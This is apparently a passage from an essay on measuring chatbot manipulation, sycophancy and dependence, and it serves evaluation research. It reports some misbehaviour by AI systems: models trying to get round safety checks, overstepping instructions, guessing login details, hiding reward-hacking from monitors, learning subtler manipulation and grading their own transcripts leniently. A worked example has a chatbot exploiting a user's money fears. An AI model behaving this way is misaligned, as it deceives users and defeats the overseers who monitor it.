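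There was no detectable association among people who talked about travel. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic produced the effect. This is plausible, but the travel group was only a third as large, so an association there would have been harder to detect.

Deliberation also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while chatbot conversations produced no detectable change (+0.03). Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after chatbot conversations and less spread out after deliberation, although the increase after chatbot conversations was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, but did not test this.

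The case for using deliberation as the standard is that people can accept it without first agreeing on whether a wealth tax is a good idea, though they still have to agree that deliberation is a fair way to form opinions. As Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. A chatbot might also give people better information than the deliberative poll did, and then a difference in the resulting opinions would count in the chatbot's favour.

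People in these discussions may also change their minds for poor reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes research in which statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change, but also a study of 65 people in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect. A personal story can be relevant evidence, but it can also make disagreement feel unkind. If participants moved towards their group partly to get along with it, a chatbot that matches their opinions is matching the results of social pressure as well as reasoning.

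The comparison is most useful as a warning. If a company's chatbot moved opinion in the opposite direction from the deliberative result on a question where the company had a financial interest, such as how much user data chatbots should collect, someone ought to investigate. A match can't clear a chatbot of undue influence, because the chatbot could produce the same average by making people feel guilty. The comparison also can't settle an individual case, because it uses averages across many people.

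### Where the evidence is

| Standard | User's words | Chatbot's words | Operator's instructions | Outside the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Weaknesses the user revealed | Attempts to exploit them | The hidden aim | Whether training rewarded manipulation |
| Legal doctrine | Vulnerability, earlier intentions | Claims of expertise, haste, affection | Whether the operator planned the tactics | What the person did, paid and received |
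| Accuracy | Which claims the user accepted | Claims to check, facts left out | Orders to distort or omit facts | The facts themselves |
| Endorsement on reflection | Later comments, if the user learns what happened | What the person needs to know about | What the person needs to know about | The person's considered answer |

An LLM rater that sees only the transcript can therefore identify tactics and vulnerabilities reasonably well. It can't reliably identify hidden aims, unfair results or what the user would think on reflection. Phrases such as "you've convinced me" help detect belief change but add almost nothing to any of these judgments.

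### One conversation, conflicting verdicts

Suppose a chain of garages runs the chatbot that advised the man with the old car. Its hidden instructions are to persuade people to repair their cars and to use any money worries they mention. The man says he lost his job in the spring and is tired of breaking down at night. The chatbot gives him correct figures for the repair and for a new car's loss of value, then adds, "With no salary coming in, can you really afford a mistake?" He replies, "You're right, I hadn't thought of that," and pays one of the chain's garages 900 euros, the normal price, for a repair that works.

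A month later he learns about the instructions. After thinking it over, he says he had enough savings for a new car and would have bought one, because he cared more about reliability than about money.

- By the standard of *hidden influence*, this was manipulation. The chatbot concealed its aim and exploited his fear about money.
- Under the *legal doctrine*, a court would have some evidence of vulnerability and pressure, and he did depart from his earlier leaning. But he got a good repair at a normal price, so it would probably not find the result unfair enough.
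- By the standard of *accuracy*, there was nothing wrong. He correctly believed that repairing the car was cheaper.
- By the standard of *endorsement on reflection*, the influence was undue, because he rejects the decision it led him to make.

If there were no instructions and no remark about his salary, and the chatbot were instead honestly mistaken about how often the fault comes back, it would fail the standard of accuracy but no longer fail the standard of hidden influence. The man would still reject the decision once he knew the facts. To distinguish an honest mistake from manipulation, researchers would have to ask him separately whether he objects to the decision and whether he objects to how the chatbot influenced it.

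Two people who understand every message in a conversation the same way could still disagree about whether the influence was undue, because they apply different standards. It would be better to have them label hidden aims, exploited weaknesses, false claims and unfair results separately. Readers could then combine the labels according to their own standards.

### What the EU's ban requires

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems. The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's guidelines, all of these conditions have to hold:

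1. Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

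There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as a fifth condition and calls the overall threshold high, with some very subjective elements.

The chatbot's messages are good evidence of the *technique*, particularly if they contain false claims or invented deadlines. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to manipulate users, because the ban also covers systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. But it doesn't cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions, and incidental false statements may be exempt too. An authority can't tell from a single transcript whether a tactic was incidental, but finding it in thousands of transcripts would be strong evidence that it wasn't.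 The ban can apply even if the user was aware of the technique. The part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, given on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, includes techniques that people notice but can't resist.

Transcripts are much weaker evidence of *distorted behaviour*, because they don't show what the user would otherwise have decided. A change of belief isn't enough unless it affects what people do. But an authority has to show only that the technique is likely to distort behaviour, usually that of an average member of the group it targets. A randomised experiment could help show this, for example by comparing how many people buy a supplement with and without an invented deadline. When manipulation is highly personalised, the authority may have to examine specific individuals, and such an experiment would be weaker evidence about them.

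Evidence of *harm* usually comes from bank statements or medical records. The chatbot's words may still be enough to show that harm was likely, for example if it encouraged someone to injure themselves. The man with the vitamin subscription is losing 60 euros a month, which may not be significant harm. The number of people affected matters too, but the effect on each person still has to be significant.

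The requirement of harm makes the ban much narrower than the philosophical standard of hidden influence. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply to it because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The ban probably wouldn't apply to the garage's chatbot either, since the man got a sound repair at a normal price.

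A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The user's words are more useful here because they may reveal age, disability or unemployment, and even temporary unemployment can count. Loneliness doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation, although exploiting it may violate Article 5(1)(a).

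Nobody yet knows how much weight authorities will give to transcripts. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. About a year after the bans took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no authority had announced enforcement action under them.

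## Using the measure as a safety metric

Companies can already use a transcript score to choose between models or decide which users to warn. These uses need very different amounts of evidence. A score that is wrong nine times out of ten can still help a researcher find conversations worth reading, but nobody should use it to tell a person that they depend on a chatbot.

### Six uses and the evidence each requires

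The table starts with the least demanding use.

| Use | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Exploring logs | Flagged chats contain the state more often than random chats do |
| Comparing two model versions in a randomised test | The score follows users' own ratings or behaviour, and the rater makes the same errors with both versions |
| Tracking a trend | The same, plus checks that the users, the rater and the rubric have not changed |
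| Reporting a public rate | Sensitivity and specificity on the same kind of traffic, with the uncertainty they add |
| Intervening with one user | The share of correct flags among people like this user, and a trial of the intervention |
| Training a model on the score | Outcomes for users, measured separately after the training |

A score used to explore logs doesn't need to be very accurate, because a person reads every conversation it flags. If one conversation in 2,000 shows dependence, but one in ten flagged conversations does, a reader finds cases 200 times as fast by reading the flagged ones. False flags only waste reading time. But the reader can't work out how common dependence is from the flagged conversations, because the score may miss most cases.

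A randomised test can tolerate more error than a public rate. Suppose version A of a chatbot distorts beliefs in 0.10% of conversations and version B in 0.06%. The rater finds half of these cases and wrongly flags 0.02% of the other conversations, whichever version produced them. It therefore flags 0.07% of A's conversations and 0.05% of B's. Both rates are wrong and the difference is half its true size, but the company still picks the better version.

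Rare states require very large tests, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in flags from 0.05% to 0.04%, a company needs about 700,000 conversations with each version. OpenAI met this problem when it compared how often different models gave undesired replies in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) warns of wide error bars, because such replies are very rare and the tests were fairly small. (A system card is a document in which a company describes a model's safety tests.)

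To intervene with one user, a company needs a score that is right about individuals. How often it has to be right depends on how much harm a mistaken intervention could do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take a break after extended use. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, but wrongly restricting someone's access or alerting their family could do a lot. Even a correct warning could make a lonely person feel watched, so the company should also randomly assign flagged users to receive the intervention or not, and ask both groups some weeks later how they are doing.

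### Trends that rise when no user has changed

Suppose a rater flags 0.1% of work conversations and 1.0% of personal ones as showing dependence, and neither rate changes between January and June. Meanwhile, the company launches a voice feature, and personal conversations grow from 20% to 40% of the total.

| | Work chats (0.1% flagged) | Personal chats (1.0% flagged) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
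| January | 80% | 20% | 0.28% |
| June | 60% | 40% | 0.46% |
| June, reweighted | 80% | 20% | 0.28% |

The overall rate rises by 64% even though people who use the chatbot for the same purpose are no more dependent than before. The rise disappears when the company reweights June's figure by multiplying the rate for each kind of conversation by that kind's share in January. Without this step, the company could mistake an improvement for a deterioration. If a new model had cut both of June's rates by a fifth, the overall rate would still have risen, to 0.37%.

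Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, gives an example from training. A classifier looked for episodes in which the model used or searched for login details it should not have had. On a fixed set of older tasks, it flagged none of the new model's episodes and fewer than 0.01% of each earlier model's. Across all of the new model's training tasks, some of them newer, it flagged 0.43% of episodes. Comparing this figure with the earlier models' rates would make the new model look much worse, but the rates come from different sets of tasks.

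Reweighting corrects only for differences that the company records. The "personal conversations" category might contain more bereaved people in June than in January, and reweighting would not correct for that. Reweighting can also remove a real effect of the new model. If a warmer chatbot leads people to confide in it instead of using it for spreadsheets, the growth in personal conversations is part of that effect, so the company should publish both the original and the reweighted rate.

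A new rater or rubric needs a different fix. The company keeps a frozen sample, say 100,000 conversations from January, and has both the old and new raters score it. If the old rater flags 280 and the new one flags 364, the switch alone raised the rate by 30%. The company should then compare June's rate with 0.364%. It should also have both raters score some of June's conversations, because they may disagree more about new topics than old ones.

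Small changes to a test can substantially change its scores. OpenAI measured how often its models tried to get round a safety check after the check had blocked them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so in 5% of runs on the original test and 7.3% on a slightly updated version. Sampling error or an update to the model may explain part of the increase. OpenAI also ran the updated tests on GPT-6 Astra, which allows a fair comparison with the models it released later. It warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable.

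Longer conversations also raise the share of conversations flagged, and false flags are only part of the reason. In one OpenAI test, an AI agent worked through a series of tasks in a single session. When the researchers increased the series from seven tasks to twelve, the share of sessions flagged for overstepping the agent's instructions rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. If every task carried the same risk, the share would have risen to about 14%, so the number of tasks accounts for roughly half of the increase.

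Finally, users may pick up the chatbot's vocabulary. Suppose a chatbot often uses the phrase "that reframes things", and a rater treats it as a sign that a user has changed their mind. After a few months, users may type it even when they haven't changed their minds. Researchers can check for this by counting the phrase in the first messages of new conversations, before the chatbot has argued for anything. If it has become more common there too, the phrase is probably just spreading, and researchers need to test it against belief ratings again.

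### What a model learns from the score

A developer can use a score for undue influence to train the model to exert less of it. Training makes replies that earn a high reward more likely, so the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the rater flags a reply. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer manipulating users or by manipulating them in language that the rater doesn't flag. If manipulation also earns users' approval, the second option brings more reward.

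Suppose a model manipulates users in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and the rater flags 80 of them. After training, the model manipulates users in 50 conversations, and the rater flags five. The number of flags has fallen by 94%, but manipulation has fallen by only half. The rater's sensitivity has dropped from 80% to 10%, so the validation done before training no longer applies.

A score that uses only the user's words has the same weakness, because the chatbot influences what users write. If the rater looks for messages such as "I can't cope without you", the chatbot may learn to change the subject whenever a user starts talking about their feelings. The flags would disappear, but lonely users with nobody else to tell would lose the chance to talk about those feelings.

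Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated the general problem in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote down its intention to do so in its reasoning. When they penalised the model for plans that a monitor found, it stopped writing about cheating but continued most of it. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied manipulation by training chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Using a language model to filter manipulative replies out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation.

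Anthropic reports that its models learned a behavior nobody meant to reward. In some training tasks, the model faced a login screen without a password and was rewarded for guessing one. In a later test on tasks that had not rewarded guessing, every Claude model Anthropic tested tried to guess login details in every run. Anthropic had checked the training tasks with older, less capable models, which missed some of the shortcuts. A manipulation score could fail in the same way if researchers validate it on one model and then use it to train a more capable one.

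Newer models also have more control over the reasoning that a monitor reads. OpenAI instructed several models to reason in a particular way, such as thinking about something unrelated to the question. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The models were following instructions, so these results don't show what they do unprompted. But a model with this much control could probably learn to avoid the wording that a manipulation rater looks for.

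Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the model's written reasoning, which should help keep that reasoning informative. For influence on users, a company could train on a rater's score but judge the result with surveys of users' beliefs that it never uses in training. It would also have to limit how often it uses the surveys to choose between models, because picking the best of 20 versions is a mild form of training on the surveys, and the chosen version's result will be partly luck.

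Training on the score is sometimes reasonable, since a model that flatters people less because a rater penalised flattery may really be better for them. But developers should also check related behaviours, because discouraging people from good plans is hardly better than praising bad ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated.

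### What the latest system cards measure

Both companies now publish results on sycophancy, emotional reliance or manipulation. The results in this table all concern what a model did or could do:

| Result | Conversations | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance | Simulated users | Share of the model's replies that comply with policy |
| GPT-5.1: mixed results on emotional reliance | Difficult conversations and live traffic | Undesired replies by the model |
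| Claude Mythos 5.1: less sycophantic than earlier models | Simulated users | Another model's ratings of its behaviour |
| Claude Mythos 5.1: inconclusive on influence campaigns | Simulated targets | The model's skill at running a campaign |

None of these results is based on user outcomes, such as changes in belief or dependence, or on the language of real users. They can show that a chatbot has become less likely to encourage dependence, but not that fewer people depend on it.

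OpenAI tests for emotional reliance by having a simulated user hold a long conversation with the model and try to draw it into unsafe replies. This is better than rating one reply to a fixed transcript because the simulated user can respond to what the model writes. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. They also have no lives outside the conversation, so the test can't measure whether the chatbot displaces other parts of a user's life.

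The results for GPT-5.1 show why test conversations alone are not enough. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in difficult test conversations, but better in a randomised comparison on live traffic, with high statistical confidence. Both results can be right, because the test conversations were typically very long and already contained undesired replies from older models, whereas most live conversations are easier. A company that relied only on the test conversations might have held back a model that was safer for most people, but with live traffic alone it might have missed a problem that affects its most vulnerable users.

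Anthropic's behavioural audit is broader. For each model, an investigator model, often playing the user, conducts about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. A separate judge model rates every session on several dozen scales. The sycophancy scale covers unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and another covers encouragement of delusions. Because Anthropic chose the scenarios to probe unusual situations, it uses the scores mainly to compare models and doesn't present them as estimates of how often users encounter sycophancy.

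The results of an automated audit also depend on which model judges it. Claude Mythos 5 judged this audit, and Anthropic found that its successor, Mythos 5.1, grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. If Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 as the next judge, a small improvement could come from the change of judge. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz writes that Claude also did most of the evaluation of that earlier model.

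The test of influence campaigns measures how well a model could help someone manipulate the public, not whether the model manipulates the person it is talking to. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a similar simulated operation. The audit and the influence test both reappear in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

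Companies could also measure user outcomes with existing methods. OpenAI and MIT have given dependence questionnaires to participants in a randomised trial of ChatGPT. Running a smaller version of that trial with each major model would show whether models with better scores on emotional reliance also have less dependent users.

### Whose language the rater gets wrong

Even a rater that is accurate overall may do much worse for some groups of users. People writing in a second language may hedge less because they know fewer ways to soften a sentence, and a rater could mistake this for certainty. A rater could also misread dialect. In African American English, "I be asking it what to do" describes a habit. A rater that treats it as equivalent to "I'm asking it what to do", which describes the present moment, would miss possible evidence of dependence.

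In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Current language models understand dialects far better, but they may not be equally good at inferring what speakers of every dialect believe or feel.

Neurodivergent users are harder to rate, because a rater may understand every word and still draw the wrong conclusion. An autistic woman might ask a chatbot to check the tone of every email before she sends it. A rater using a rubric for dependence could easily flag her, but the chatbot may be an aid that lets her do a job that used to exhaust her. A user who asks the same question three times may be anxious for reassurance, or may want an answer without figures of speech. Researchers would have to ask these users what the chatbot does for them.

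Overall accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose that 1% of native speakers and 1% of non-native speakers are dependent, and that a rater finds 80% of them in each group. Among users who are not dependent, it wrongly flags 1% of native speakers and 3% of non-native speakers. About 45% of flags are then correct for native speakers, but only 21% for non-native speakers. If non-native speakers make up 5% of users, the overall false-positive rate is 1.1%, barely above the 1% rate for native speakers. A random validation sample of 500 users would include about 25 non-native speakers and, on average, less than one false flag among them.

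Companies therefore need to recruit enough people from smaller groups and report error rates for each group. Translating an English test is not enough, because the way people express doubt and politeness varies by language. OpenAI's older benchmarks covered multiple languages. Anthropic acknowledges that most sessions in its behavioural audit are in English and that the results give too little weight to problems in other languages.

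### The cost to privacy

Someone who asks a chatbot about a car repair has not agreed to an assessment of how easily they change their mind. The assessment might also reveal that they are lonely or losing touch with reality, even if they did not choose to disclose it. If the company stores the assessment, employees might look it up, hackers might steal it, and a court might demand it. A list of lonely, easily persuaded people would be very useful to a fraudster. Users who know about the scoring may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including those who have nobody else to talk to.

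Privacy also conflicts with good validation. Checking whether flags are correct requires reading conversations or questioning the people who had them. Using a frozen sample means keeping private conversations for longer, and checking error rates by dialect or diagnosis means collecting even more sensitive information. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to all this, but people with something to hide are less likely to volunteer.

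The best reason to measure influence anyway is that users may not notice it. People tend to approve of conversations that distort their beliefs, so a company that relies on approval ratings may reward the behaviour it should prevent. If the company refused to infer anything about users, it would still have this incentive and would lose one way of discovering the damage. Companies already make some inferences about users. OpenAI applies stricter rules to people it predicts are under 18, and has a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations.

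A company can get much of the benefit without keeping records on individual users. It can score a random sample of conversations, add the results to a total and delete the individual scores. The total is enough to compare two models or track a trend. Scoring identifiable people is harder to justify, and outside emergencies a company should ask for their consent first. It should never let its advertising or sales teams use the scores.

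### A checklist for published figures

Readers can ask the following questions about any published figure. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update to ChatGPT reduced undesired replies to people in distress by 65–80%.

1. *Does the figure describe the chatbot's behaviour, the user's words or the user's state?* OpenAI's figure describes the chatbot's replies, so it can't show that users became less distressed.
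2. *Out of which conversations, and how many?* A fall of 70% could be from 10% to 3% of difficult test conversations, or from 0.10% to 0.03% of ordinary traffic.
3. *What did the researchers check the score against?* Users' own ratings or actions are better evidence about users than labels from people who read the same transcript.
4. *How many flags are correct, and how many cases does the rater miss?* Look for the number of labelled conversations and a margin of error that includes the rater's mistakes.
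5. *What is the comparison?* Random assignment is best. Otherwise, the users, rater, rubric and length of conversations should be the same on both sides, or the researchers should have corrected for the differences.
6. *Did the developer use the score to train or choose the model?* If so, look for improvement on a measure that played no part in either.
7. *For whom does the rater work badly?* Error rates should be available for each major language and for groups whose way of writing it might misread.
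8. *Who can see an individual's score, and what may they do with it?* If the purpose is only to publish a rate, nobody needs to keep the individual scores.
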